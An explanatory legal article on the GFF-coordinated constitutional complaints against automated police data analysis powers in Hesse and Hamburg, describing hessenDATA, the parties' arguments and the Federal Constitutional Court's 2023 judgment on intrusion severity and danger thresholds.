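# The GFF constitutional complaints against automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

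## The two police laws and the people who challenged them

Each of Germany's sixteen federal states writes its own police law. In 2018 Hesse became the first state to give its police an express power of automated data analysis. This analysis uses software to link personal data that the police already store and find connections between people, groups, objects and events. The state of Hamburg adopted a close copy of the provision in 2019. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, roughly "Society for Civil Rights"), a litigation organisation in Berlin, coordinated a constitutional complaint against each provision. Such a complaint asks the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) to find that an act of the state, here a statute, violates the complainant's fundamental rights. On 16 February 2023 the court decided both cases in one judgment and found part of each provision unconstitutional.

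### What the two provisions allowed

Section 25a of the Hessian Security and Public Order Act (HSOG) took effect on 4 July 2018, and Section 49 of Hamburg's Act on Data Processing by the Police (HmbPolDVG) on 24 December 2019. *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), the German text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's judgment, contains the full text of both sections. Each section has three paragraphs, and most of their wording is identical.

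Paragraph 1 of each provision allows the police to process stored personal data with an automated application in "justified individual cases", a phrase that neither provision defines. The police need one of two grounds. Under the crime-prevention alternative, the analysis must serve as a precaution against offences listed in Section 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a catalogue written for telephone surveillance. This alternative does not require any danger. Under the danger alternative, the analysis must serve to avert a danger to the existence or security of the Federation or a state, to a person's life, limb or liberty, or to property of significant value that the public has an interest in preserving.

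Under paragraph 2, the software may establish relationships between persons, groups, institutions, organisations, objects and matters, filter out insignificant information, match incoming findings to known facts, and evaluate stored data statistically. The list is not exhaustive, because the words "in particular" precede it.

Paragraph 3 requires an order from the leadership of the police authority to set up the application or change it substantially. The state's data protection commissioner must be heard beforehand, or afterwards if the matter is urgent, but has no veto over the order. The order covers the application as a whole, not each search. Hesse's interior minister reported five general orders up to June 2019, each for a type of crime or threat. The Hessian commissioner later told the court that no others had followed and that the police were still working under those five.

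The differences between the two texts are small, but lawyers argued over some of them:

| | Hesse, Section 25a | Hamburg, Section 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | "stored" personal data | personal data stored in "police filing systems" |
| Name of the operation | data analysis (*Datenanalyse*) | data interpretation (*Datenauswertung*) |
| Necessity | no express requirement | processing must be "necessary" for one of the two grounds |
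| Environmental damage | a further ground, if as serious as the other harms | no such ground |
| Who orders the application | head of the authority or a delegated official | police president or deputy |

The difference in the first row matters most. Hesse's word "stored" doesn't specify who stored the data, whereas Hamburg's wording limits the software to the police's own systems. This limit is real but may be weak, as the complainants replied that the police can enlarge their own databases under fairly lax conditions.

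Hamburg's bill originally used the Hessian word "analysis". After an expert hearing, the legislators replaced it, mainly to make clear that no self-learning system would evaluate content on its own. The interior senator (the city-state's interior minister) told the committee that Hamburg planned neither predictive policing nor anything like a *Rasterfahndung*, a computerised search for people who fit a profile. He had in mind a better version of what detectives used to do by hand. But Section 49 itself rules out no technique, and how far changing one noun could rule any out was bound to be disputed.

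### hessenDATA

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a platform made by the US company Palantir, for its police and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The police were already using the software when the legislature added Section 25a in 2018 to give the practice its own legal basis.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the official English version of the judgment, summarises the reasons given in the bill. The police kept data in many unconnected systems with different purposes, users and types of data, so signs of imminent crimes went unnoticed. The drafters cited the NSU (National Socialist Underground), a neo-Nazi group whose nationwide series of murders had exposed problems in the flow of information. In court, the Hessian government added that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face a growing and increasingly varied volume of digital material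 that they cannot search by hand under time pressure.

Three databases feed the platform automatically:

- POLAS, the police information system, with data from law enforcement;
- ComVor, the case-handling system for all proceedings;
- CRIME-ST, a case management system for "preventive" data that may serve future investigations.

The platform receives copies of the relevant data and synchronises them at regular intervals. According to the interior minister, this also ensures that deletion deadlines are met. ComVor in particular worried the data protection commissioners, because it records everything the police handle and therefore includes people who have done nothing wrong. Hamburg's commissioner made the same point about the equivalent systems there, which hold data on a considerable number of people who did nothing to cause their inclusion.

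Officers also use telephone traffic data, including the results of cell-tower queries, which return every phone that was in an area at a given time. They use the contents of seized mobile phones and the messages that Hessian police stations exchange over an internal telex system. Data from other states, the Federation or foreign countries are not added automatically, but the police can request them within the legal limits and then add them. In individual cases, they can also add material from wiretaps and the bugging of homes, and social network data if a court has ordered it. The platform does not include the intelligence services' data and has no direct connection to the internet.

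hessenDATA can evaluate social media data only if somebody has obtained and entered it, which qualifies the warning by the GFF and its partners that the platform also evaluates social media. The NSU argument for the platform is also limited, because the murders were a nationwide series and the automatic connections reach only the Hessian police's own three databases. The platform could therefore solve at most the part of the problem that lay inside Hesse.

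Any workstation in the Hessian police network can technically reach hessenDATA, but only specially trained officers may open the data. There were 2,099 of them at the time of the court's hearing. Most are criminal investigators, and their access rights depend on their unit.

Hamburg had no comparable platform and, by its own account, had not tried to build one. Bavaria had signed a framework contract with Palantir that allows other states to order the product without their own tender, but Hamburg had not decided whether to use it. The Hamburg complaint therefore challenged a statutory power that the police had not yet used.

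### The right at stake

Both complaints rest mainly on the right to informational self-determination, which is not named in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court derived the right from the free development of personality in Article 2(1) and human dignity in Article 1(1) when it ruled on a planned national census in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983).

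The 1983 Census Act would have obliged residents to answer questions about their religion, occupation, housing and journey to work. It also let officials compare some of the answers with the civil registers, correct the registers, and pass individual records without names to ministries and municipalities. The judges accepted the questions, provided the legislature added safeguards, but struck down the register comparison and the transfers to other authorities. Both concerned the further use of data, as do Section 25a and Section 49.

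The judges reasoned that computers had made it possible to keep data indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other collections into a personality profile that the person concerned can neither check nor control. People who cannot tell who knows what about them may start to adjust their behaviour. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration may stay at home, which harms both that person and a democracy that depends on participation. The court therefore concluded that each person has the authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their own personal data.

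If the burden depends on how data may be linked and used, even a harmless item can matter, because it can become revealing in a new combination. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore held that no data can count as insignificant any more under automatic processing, which turned out to be important for police software.

The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only through a statute that clearly defines the conditions and extent of the restriction, keeps it proportionate, and provides organisational and procedural safeguards. Authorities may use data only for the purposes fixed by law, and they may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes still to be decided.

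### How to attack a statute nobody has applied to you

A person can normally file a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe only after receiving a decision from an authority and losing in the ordinary courts. According to the court's *Information sheet*, a person can challenge a statute directly only in exceptional cases, if the law affects them individually, presently and directly. The court must receive the complaint within one year of the law's entry into force.

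According to the Federal Constitutional Court's page on complaints against legislation, a law affects someone personally and presently if it probably touches that person's own fundamental rights, and directly if it needs no further act to carry it out. A police analysis power appears to fail the last condition, since nothing happens to anybody until an officer starts a search. The census complainants had the same difficulty in 1983, but the court made an exception and heard them, not least because officials were to enforce the census against the whole population within a very short time.

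Secret measures are different because a person cannot go to court over a search they never hear of. In *Stellungnahme Verfassungsbeschwerde HSOG HVSG*, a brief for the Hessian complainants, Singelnstein (2022) reviewed the possible remedies and argued that none works. Hessian law requires the police to notify people of certain covert measures, but not of analysis under Section 25a. A person can ask the police what data they hold, but the law allows so many exceptions that the person could not reliably tell from the answer whether an analysis had taken place. A preventive lawsuit would have to name a specific act of processing, which the complainants cannot identify.

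The Hessian State Chancellery, the office of the state's premier, disagreed and considered the complaint inadmissible. It argued that the complainants should have sought other remedies first and had paid too little attention to how Section 25a works together with the rest of Hessian law. It also held that the general duties to inform, notify and disclose applied to Section 25a. Hesse's data protection commissioner contradicted it on notification. Singelnstein's position seems stronger, since the Hessian notification rule refers to other measures by number and omits Section 25a. The court allowed the direct challenge to the crime-prevention alternative, but not all of the other challenges in the complaints.

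Both groups of complainants filed near the end of the one-year time limit. In Hesse, Section 25a had been in force since 4 July 2018, and the complainants filed on 2 July 2019. In Hamburg, the year ran from 24 December 2019. The complaint reached the court on 20 November 2020, about a month early, and the complainants sent a supplement on 21 December, still within the deadline.

### The GFF, its partners and the complainants

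The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) chooses cases for the precedent they may set. In its annual report for 2018 and 2019, it counted more than 40 cases and described taking excessive surveillance to court as one of its most important aims. To challenge the bulk storage of air passenger data, it filed a series of suits before civil and administrative courts, which improved the odds that one court would quickly refer the question to the European Court of Justice. Two of the cases got there. The GFF challenges surveillance statutes partly because the state often interferes with people's rights in secret, so those affected do not notice.

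The GFF coordinates both police cases but is not a complainant in either. Individuals bring the complaints, local groups support them, and law professors argue the cases. The constitutional court's rules allow qualified law professors to represent parties, as lawyers do. Tobias Singelnstein, of Goethe University Frankfurt, argued the Hessian case, and Sebastian Golla, a junior professor at Ruhr University Bochum, wrote the Hamburg complaint. Two GFF lawyers also represented one complainant each, Sarah Lincoln in the Hessian case and Bijan Moini in the Hamburg case.

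In Hesse the partners were the Humanist Union, a civil liberties association; the data protection group dieDatenschützer Rhein Main; and FIfF, an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. In Hamburg the partners, who took the initiative themselves, were the local Humanist Union, the Critical Law Students, the Association of Democratic Lawyers and the journalists' union dju. The Humanistische Union's *Hamburg umstrittenes Verfassungsschutzgesetz beschlossen* (2020) records that some of them announced in January 2020 that they would challenge both the police law and the intelligence law with the GFF at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

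The best-known Hessian complainant is Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher and the daughter of the Jewish resistance fighter Peter Gingold. The domestic intelligence service has observed her since her youth because of her anti-fascist activity, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. Franz Josef Hanke, a journalist and regional chairman of the Humanist Union in Marburg, feared that people under threat of surveillance would no longer confide in him by phone or email, according to the group's press release on the filing, *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Polizeigesetz und Verfassungsschutzgesetz Hessen eingelegt*. Seda Başay-Yıldız is a lawyer. Klaus Landefeld sits on the board of the internet industry association eco and on the supervisory board of DE-CIX, which runs a large internet exchange in Frankfurt. The press release gives only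 Başay-Yıldız's and Landefeld's positions and doesn't explain why the police might take an interest in them.

The GFF and the Humanist Union count seven Hessian complainants. The judgment lists five, without names, and neither organisation explains the difference. Singelnstein told the court that at least three of the complainants, numbers 3 to 5, had indicated that the police or criminal investigators had already put them under surveillance. He added that they did not have to provide such indications, because the court does not expect complainants to accuse themselves of a crime to show that a law affects them.

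The judgment lists six complainants for Hamburg, including the defence lawyer Britta Eder, the journalist Katharina Schipkowski of the newspaper *taz*, an activist, and Sebastian Friedrich, a freelance journalist for the broadcaster NDR and others. Friedrich has investigated the militant right and right-wing terrorism, and many of his informants need special protection. In the Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Trojaner-Einsatz durch Verfassungsschutz und Predicitive-Policing-Befugnisse der Polizei in Hamburg*, he said he could hardly drive across Germany to ask a contact one short question in person.

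Friedrich, however, was talking about spyware on phones, and Hanke was worried about phone calls and email. Both feared interception, which neither Section 25a nor Section 49 permits. Data analysis is less dramatic but affects more people. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that a shared address or football club can be enough for the software to link two people. If so, a lawyer who defends suspects or a reporter who meets extremists could easily appear in an analysis of someone else.

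Both complaints also challenged powers of the domestic intelligence services. In Hesse these included the use of undercover agents and the tracking of mobile phones, and in Hamburg the challenged power was the use of spyware without a court order. The court separated those claims from the police cases in November 2022.

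## Is analysing data the police already hold a new intrusion?

The obvious defence of both laws is that neither lets the police collect new data. The police obtained every record in hessenDATA under another power with its own conditions, and the software only analyses those records. The complainants therefore had to show that the analysis is itself an interference, meaning a state act that restricts a fundamental right and needs its own justification.

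The complainants argue that linking records from separate systems creates knowledge that none of the records contained, and so burdens people in a way that the original collection did not. They consider this burden heavy because neither law limits the kind or amount of data, or what the software may do with them. The results can amount to a profile of someone's personality, and the files include many people who never gave the police a reason to look into them. Even if the court accepted that the analysis is a new burden, the states could still win if it found that burden to be light.

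### Two earlier rulings

When the Hessian complainants filed in 2019, the closest precedent concerned the *Rasterfahndung*, or profile search. *Präventive Rasterfahndung* (Haverkamp, 2009) defines this as a search in which the police obtain personal data from other public or private bodies and have a computer pick out everyone who matches features fixed in advance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), which concerned the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia, held that such searches are constitutional only if there is a specific danger to high-ranking interests such as a person's life or the security of the state. The police may not use them merely as a precaution, and a general threat like the one since the attacks of 11 September 2001 is not enough.

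The Hessian State Chancellery objected to the comparison and thought the complainants had not substantiated their case. Singelnstein replied that anyone who challenges a new kind of measure has to reason from rulings on measures of similar weight. He treated the 2006 conditions as a minimum because he considered Section 25a more intrusive than a profile search, and the federal data protection commissioner agreed. The comparison partly works against the complainants, because a profile search draws in outside records about people who may never have dealt with the police, whereas hessenDATA adds no such records automatically. But a profile search requires the police to decide beforehand what they are looking for, and Section 25a does not.

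While the case was pending, the Federal Constitutional Court issued a much closer precedent, *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020). It concerned a database that the police and intelligence services share to fight international terrorism. Since 2015, Section 6a of the act governing the database had allowed "extended use" of the data, defined by the same four operations that appear in paragraph 2 of the Hessian and Hamburg provisions.

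The judges called this data mining. They found an interference both in the further use of previously separate data and in the new knowledge the authorities could gain from it. Officials could use practically every available IT method to analyse the data in several steps, which could lead to new suspicions and then to operations against people. Although the authorities had apparently never used Section 6a, the court struck down the clause on prosecuting terrorist offences because it set no sufficient threshold. It rejected the rest of the complaint.

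The Federal Constitutional Court decided that case on 10 November 2020 and announced the decision on 11 December, three weeks after it had received the Hamburg complaint. The Hessian complainants took up the ruling in a brief of 10 May 2021. The comparison was imperfect because the anti-terror database also contained data from the intelligence services, which the court had counted as part of the burden, while hessenDATA does not use those services' data. According to Singelnstein, the brief argued that the interference was not much lighter merely because intelligence information enters only indirectly. hessenDATA reaches further in another respect, since the anti-terror database is limited to terrorism and largely to suspects and their contacts.

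### What linking adds

In a hypothetical case, a woman sees a man climb out of her neighbour's window and makes a statement, so ComVor, the Hessian case-handling system, now holds her name and address as a burglary witness. Three years later, detectives investigate another man for suspected drug trafficking, and POLAS, the police information system, lists his address in the same building. Neither record mentions the other person, but the software links the two by their address. It links them again because a fire in the garage once damaged both their cars and a patrol officer listed the owners. A detective may take the two links as a sign that they know each other, although both links arise only because they live in the same building, along with dozens of other households.

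The State Chancellery would have seen little new intrusion in this analysis. It described hessenDATA as a way to present large and confusing amounts of data clearly, and called the process "data matching". Hamburg's interior senator had similarly compared the software to a detective's work by hand.

Singelnstein considered the term "data matching" misleading because Section 25a lists the same operations as the anti-terror provision. He argued that the police can act on a trivial detail once it has gained a new meaning. Often only the new connection makes the next measure possible, so he would not assess the analysis separately from the measures that may follow it.

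Hamburg's comparison with the old detective fits the example well up to a point. An officer who typed the suspect's address into ComVor would also have found the witness. But no officer would compare every address in one system with every address in another, do the same for cars and telephone numbers, and follow up every match. The comparison leaves out how much work that would take, and police buy the software to save that work.

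### What the laws leave open

How much the software can reveal depends on which data the police may enter. The State Chancellery argued that the broad powers the complainants described did not clearly follow from Section 25a. It also pointed out that the platform had no internet connection and that officers had to start any import from social networks manually.

Singelnstein answered that, even on the Chancellery's own reading, the amount of data was potentially unlimited. The analysis could draw on anything the police may lawfully collect or obtain from other authorities and private companies. That includes public posts and photos on social networks, which Hessian law lets the police gather without a particular threshold. Requiring someone to start the import by hand does not limit how much they import. He counted the unclear wording against the law, because a legislature that creates an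 intrusive power may not leave the courts to work out its limits over years of litigation.

In Hamburg the parties disagreed mainly about method. Hamburg argued that the word "interpretation" ruled out self-learning algorithms, but the complainants' supporters expected such a system. The Humanistische Union described the complaint as a challenge to a predictive-policing power. In its 2020 statement *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Hamburger Polizeigesetz*, Linksfraktion Hamburg, the Left party's group in the state parliament, expected the court to settle whether the police may use algorithms to build personality profiles. The senator denied any plan for predictive policing, and nothing suggests that the denial was insincere.

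So the dispute was over whether plans and current practice matter at all. The complainants argued that they do not, relying on the constitutional court's April 2022 judgment on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service. Under that judgment, the severity of an interference depends on the legal and factual possibilities for using a power. Because the test includes factual possibilities, the states could still argue that no existing software does what the complainants feared.

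### Profiles and bystanders

The State Chancellery denied that hessenDATA could produce personality profiles. It argued that the software connects existing data and does not watch anybody over a long period or register nearly all of a person's movements. Singelnstein conceded that a single analysis happens at one moment, but the data may go back many years. Files from police systems, intercepted calls and the residents' register could already give an almost complete picture of the private life of a person the police are targeting. He expected the picture to become fuller. A national programme, Polizei 20/20, is meant to bring the data of twenty police authorities into a common system open to about 320,000 staff.

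In his most speculative example, a learning algorithm might infer a person's state of health from a hoarse voice or a cough in a recorded conversation. He did not know whether the Hessian software could do this and argued only that the law would allow it.

The Chancellery also claimed that the analysis does not reach uninvolved people, because the police may not collect personal data without cause. But a reason to store someone's data is not necessarily a reason to suspect them. The police have cause to record a burglary witness's name for reasons unrelated to anything she might do. As Singelnstein pointed out, ComVor holds data on witnesses, victims and people who report crimes because the police must document their work. Data from a target's social media accounts also include information about friends and relatives.

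At the court's hearing, the Hessian interior ministry instead defended the point by saying that nobody in the case-handling data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person becomes involved as soon as the system documents anything about them. It added that any item might help to prevent an offence. Under that definition, the claim about uninvolved people is true but offers no protection to anyone recorded in the system.

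The concerns about profiling and about bystanders apply to largely different people. When the police already hold a lot of data on someone, analysing it may let them reconstruct that person's life. They hold little on the burglary witness, so her risk is that the software gives a coincidence too much weight and an officer believes the result.

### A separate interference, but not always a serious one

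The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the complainants' opening claim that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data it uses. It interferes because the police use the data beyond the occasion for which they collected it. The new knowledge this produces can also burden people, sometimes more than the original collection did. The judges relied on their 2020 anti-terror decision for this reasoning, in places repeating it almost word for word.

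They conceded part of Hamburg's comparison, since it is normal for police officers to reuse old findings and combine them with new ones. But the rules on reusing data date from a time when officers did most of the combining themselves, and their working hours limited what they could find out. The software is meant to remove that limit. The court considered this a legitimate aim because it makes the police more effective, but people lose the protection the limit gave them.

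The court also described more precisely than the complainants what new knowledge the analysis produces. Some of it was already in the data, but nobody had seen it because the records were separate, as with the shared address. Some goes beyond the records, since algorithms typically work with mere correlations and can fill gaps in what the police know about a person with assumptions drawn from that person's surroundings. The result may come close to a full profile.

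The court held that only some analyses are a serious interference. If the police run a simple comparison on a small amount of data from a few defined sources, the added burden is minor, and the ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough. If the software can produce precise profiles of someone's movements, behaviour or relationships, or exposes uninvolved people to a higher risk of investigation, the interference is serious and the conditions for intrusive secret surveillance apply. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* describes the ruling as recognising "a wholly new level of intrusion" and a serious infringement in its own right. This goes a little too far as a general statement, although the overview also explains that the conditions vary with the data and the method.

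### How the court measures severity

Legislators can make the interference lighter or heavier by what they write into the law. The main factors are these:

| Factor | Lighter | Heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | the state's own police | other authorities, intelligence services, social networks |
| People included | suspects and their close contacts | anyone in the files |
| Entry into the system | by hand for each analysis | automatic, or through an internet connection |
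| Kind of data | no biometric data, short storage periods | no restriction, large stores of cell-tower data |
| Starting point | a search term based on known facts | statistical peculiarities anywhere in the data |
| Linking | a fixed number of steps before a person must intervene | many automatic steps |
| Result | simple matches, or dangerous places | a machine's assessment of how dangerous a person is |

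Restricting access to a few officers also makes the intrusion less serious, because they will probably run fewer analyses on less data. The Federal Constitutional Court even counted it in the states' favour that mass processing compares data in seconds and leads to no further action against people whose data produce no match. Most of the residents in the example would therefore suffer no disadvantage.

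On method, the judges worried most about open searches. When the police have no specific danger in view, they are more likely to find something if they tie the search to fewer known facts. But then nothing connects a person to a danger until the software does. In the example, a one-step search from the suspect's address is close to a simple comparison. But if officers used the software to find anyone who appears near several suspects at once, the witness might turn up although nobody had a question about her. The court ruled out searching large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless there is a specific reason in the individual case or the law restricts the method.

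Self-learning systems, which the court equates with artificial intelligence, can make the interference particularly severe, depending on their use. An ordinary program applies search profiles that police officers have developed from experience. A learning system can refine those profiles or create new ones, and combine them in later steps. It may assess people on its own, using criteria that no longer match what its programmers wrote, so that neither the person concerned nor a supervisor can check the result. The police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards.

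The court was also concerned that if the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might manipulate or access data without anyone noticing. It did not name Palantir in this passage.

Hamburg promised to avoid learning algorithms, but its law did not contain that promise. Even if it had, concerns would have remained, because software with fixed rules can also be so complex that its users cannot follow how it reached a result. Error rates and discrimination also matter. Automation could in principle make police work fairer, but it could also amplify existing bias. According to the GFF, this can happen when the police already stop and record some groups more often, because members of those groups then appear more often in the data and so in the results.

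### The two laws by these standards

Both provisions ranked near the severe end of the scale of intrusion on almost every factor. Neither distinguishes people who gave grounds for suspicion from those who did not. The police can include traffic accident reports and victims' names in the analysis. People who once committed an offence stay in it even if nothing suggests they will commit another.

The federal data protection commissioner told the court that a single cell-tower query returns around 100,000 items, and the Hessian commissioner reported that the results of the past two years were accessible. Hesse's interior ministry replied that such data enter the platform only to avert a danger, not for crime prevention. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that this seemed to limit the data in practice, but gave the limit little weight because the law did not set it out clearly and the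 police were not labelling data by origin.

Hamburg's narrower wording did little to limit the analysis either. Data in "police filing systems" can come from other states, foreign countries or private bodies, and the police can set up a new filing system at short notice. The judges found no significant difference between "analysis" and "interpretation", and paragraph 2 of the Hamburg provision still listed aims that require data mining. As written, both laws allowed self-learning systems, open searches and machine assessments of how dangerous someone is.

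The remaining objection was that no existing software could do all this. The court declined to examine whether this was true. A law that permits more as technology improves must meet the requirements for what it will then permit, even if the authorities do not intend to go that far.

This rule is hard on a government that is sincere about how it plans to use a law, since the court may judge the law by uses the government never wanted. But there are good reasons for it. The analysis is secret, so judges get few chances to narrow a broad power case by case, and in Hamburg there was no practice to judge by. A legislature can also avoid the problem fairly easily. If Hamburg's parliament had written its exclusion of learning algorithms into Section 49, the court could have weighed that restriction instead of a change of noun.

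The judges concluded that both laws allowed potentially very serious interferences. The police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups with one click. They could also take further measures against many people who had no legal responsibility for any danger, because an automated evaluation had led officers to mistake them for suspects.

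## How much danger must there be before the police may analyse data?

A serious interference can be constitutional. German law even allows homes to be bugged if the situation is grave enough. The complainants' second argument therefore concerned the threshold for interference, the factual situation that must exist before the police may use a power. They successfully argued that the crime-prevention alternative had no real threshold.

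### Degrees of danger

German police law grades situations by how much the police know about the harm that may come. Suppose that gangs are blowing up cash machines in buildings where people live above the bank:

- With a general risk, the police know that such explosions have become more frequent and expect more of them, but they know nothing about any particular attack.
- With a sufficiently identifiable danger, they know that two men whom they can identify have bought explosives and photographed several branches. The facts point to an attack in the next few weeks, though the police cannot yet tell where or how.
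- With a concrete danger, the men are driving to a branch with the explosives in the car, and harm is sufficiently probable unless somebody stops them.

The middle level is the usual minimum for secret police surveillance that reaches deep into private life. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's definition, specific facts must support the conclusion that a certain kind of event will happen within a foreseeable time and that particular people will be involved. The police must know enough about these people to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them. General experience alone is not enough. In the example, the police may watch the two men before the men have chosen a branch, but not everyone who uses those cash machines.

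The Hessian State Chancellery read the danger alternative as requiring a concrete danger. The Hessian police used hessenDATA in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them under the crime-prevention alternative, which requires no danger, and 2,000 under the danger alternative.

### What the complainants demanded

The complainants wanted the police to be allowed to analyse data only to protect an especially weighty interest, such as a person's life or the security of the state, and only if there was at least a sufficiently identifiable danger to it. They could rely on the 2020 anti-terror ruling, which had set that threshold for data mining to avert dangers. In the Hessian case, Singelnstein argued that the crime-prevention alternative did not even require factual indications of a particular offence.

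The State Chancellery thought that other rules filled the gap. It pointed to the general principle of proportionality and to Section 1(4) of the Hessian law, which gives the police the task of preventing expected offences. It also argued that a lower threshold was acceptable because Section 25a protected only especially weighty interests.

Singelnstein rejected the first reply because the law must state the threshold clearly too. An officer cannot tell when to stop from a description of what the police are for. The second reply is better in principle, since German courts accept weaker evidence when more important interests are at stake. But it works only if the offence catalogue is limited to attacks on such interests.

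### Three objections to the offence catalogue

Investigators use the telephone-surveillance catalogue in Section 100a(2) when somebody has probably already committed or attempted a crime, but the two police laws apply it to crimes that may not have happened yet.

The complainants' first objection was that the catalogue includes acts that the law punishes long before any harm occurs. One example is preparing a serious act of violence against the state, which a person can commit by training in the use of explosives. If the police analyse data to prevent such an offence, they are looking for signs of an act that would itself come well before an attack.

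The second objection was that some of the listed offences protect lesser interests. The list includes counterfeiting and gang theft, which are serious crimes but need not threaten anyone's life or liberty. For telephone surveillance, the offence must also be serious in the individual case, but the police laws adopted the list without this requirement. That largely defeats the Chancellery's claim that Section 25a protected only the most important interests.

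A later decision also suggests that an offence is not necessarily serious just because it is listed in the catalogue. In 2025 the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that investigators may use spyware to intercept communications only for particularly serious offences, which it identified as those with a maximum sentence of more than five years. That case concerned criminal investigations, so it did not settle which offences would justify data analysis.

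Thirdly, the catalogue belongs to a federal statute that the Bundestag often amends. Section 25a does not make clear whether it refers to the 2018 version or to whatever version is in force. Singelnstein thought the second reading more likely. If so, the Bundestag could add an offence to permit telephone surveillance and thereby widen a Hessian police power, although the Hessian parliament had never considered whether that offence justified data analysis. He feared that no legislature would take responsibility for the balance between security and privacy. The court did not rely on this objection when it assessed the threshold.

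Singelnstein also objected to the phrase "property of significant value" in the danger alternative, because it could cover an expensive private building, whereas the constitutional court's case law requires something like essential infrastructure. The Chancellery answered that other, apparently constitutional provisions use the same phrase. Singelnstein wanted the provision itself to state the narrow meaning. In its judgment, the court confirmed that property can rank with life and liberty only in this narrow sense, but it did not review Section 25a on this point because it found the claim inadmissible.

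### The defence that the law already requires an individual case

Both states relied mainly on the phrase "justified individual cases". Hamburg argued that it always required factual indications that somebody was about to commit an offence, and that an abstract danger was not enough. Hamburg said the reference to particular offences supported this reading, because officers cannot say which offence they expect without reliable knowledge of what is likely to happen.

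The Hessian Chancellery also took the phrase to require factual indications, but then weakened this requirement considerably. It said that the requirements for the forecast fall as the value of the protected interest rises, so an initial suspicion would generally be enough. German prosecutors need an initial suspicion to open an investigation. It normally concerns a past crime and is far from an identifiable danger.

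Hesse's data protection commissioner had seen how the police used the platform and considered Section 25a unconstitutional. According to the German text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's judgment, he reported that the police used hessenDATA in broader operations and projects within various fields of crime, rather than for a specific matter in a single investigation. They were still relying on the five general orders they had consulted him about in 2019, and apparently saw no need to consult him again unless the technology or the source systems changed considerably.

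The five orders alone do not prove that officers ignored the individual case, because an officer could still check the conditions before each search. The interior minister's answer to a question in the state parliament is stronger evidence. He said that an "individual case" meant an operation or a project connected with one, rather than a single investigation. A project against cash machine gangs could run for years and include hundreds of searches.

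The federal commissioner expected a similarly wide reading. He warned that the police might start an analysis because of a general rise in drug offences, or whenever somebody reported a crime. The power could then become a standard tool. It is hard to describe a power used 12,000 times a year as exceptional, but each use may have had a good reason, so the figure does not show that the power had become a standard tool.

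All three commissioners thus supported the complainants on the threshold, though they did not ask for quite the same thing:

- The Hessian commissioner called for a sufficiently identifiable danger and a duty to write down the reasons for each analysis. He also feared that the police would use a suspicion about a past crime to start a "preventive" analysis and so get around the Code of Criminal Procedure, which contained no comparable power.
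- The Hamburg commissioner wanted at least factual indications that a concrete danger was emerging. He wondered whether even a concrete danger was enough for so serious an interference, and demanded a higher threshold for data from bugged homes.
- The federal commissioner objected that neither a danger nor factual indications limited the phrase "justified individual case".

The Hamburg commissioner found it very doubtful that all the offences in the catalogue protected sufficiently important interests. The federal commissioner criticised the minor offences that the Bundestag had added to it in recent years. Singelnstein could also cite the Hessian and federal commissioners in support of his objection to the changing reference.

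### A lower threshold for a narrower analysis

On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the crime-prevention alternative unconstitutional in both states but left the danger alternative in force. Its press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis for the prevention* (2023), describes the permitted grounds for analysis as falling "far short" of an identifiable danger.

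The judges did not demand that threshold for every kind of analysis. They matched the conditions to the severity of the interference:

| What the analysis can do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Interfere seriously with people's rights | at least an identifiable danger, and an especially weighty interest |
| Interfere less seriously | either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or an especially weighty interest with a lower threshold |
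| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or identify only dangerous places | compliance with the ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough |

Even in the last row the police need some reason for the analysis.

A legislature that wants to let the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must therefore make the analysis less intrusive. In the cash machine example, it might let officers compare the police's own records of earlier explosions and the suspects in them. The search would have a fixed number of steps and exclude witnesses' names and telephone data. It might then be lawful even if the police knew only that a series of explosions was under way. With only that knowledge, they could not search everything in ComVor, the case-handling system, using software free to look for any pattern.

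The legislature must set the essential limits itself, including which databases the police may connect to the platform and how far they may do so automatically. It may leave technical details to the administration, as long as the authorities document and publish their rules. The court required publication to make up for the lack of lawsuits against secret analyses.

The law must exclude from such early analyses all information from bugged homes and from secret remote searches of computers. It may admit data from other serious intrusions only if the data offer a specific lead for averting a comparably grave danger, at least in the medium term. The police must label or separate sensitive data before the analysis begins, because afterwards it is too late to keep the software from using them.

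In *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU*, a statement for a hearing of the Bundestag's interior committee, Löffelmann (2024) reads the ruling as a stepped system that leaves legislatures wide room. He notes that the judges gave fewer detailed instructions than in many of their other security cases. They named many factors that affect severity but did not fix how much each one counts, so parliaments have freedom but cannot easily know in advance whether a law that permits early analysis is narrow enough.

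### Why "individual case" was not enough

Because Hesse and Hamburg had limited neither the data nor the methods, they had to meet the strictest conditions. The Bundesverfassungsgericht first found it unclear what counted as an individual case. It rejected the minister's definition of a case as a "project" and would not have accepted a single investigation either, because every use of every item of data must matter for averting at least an identifiable danger. The interior ministry said at the hearing that officers checked the conditions for each analysis, but the judges replied that the law would have to require these checks.

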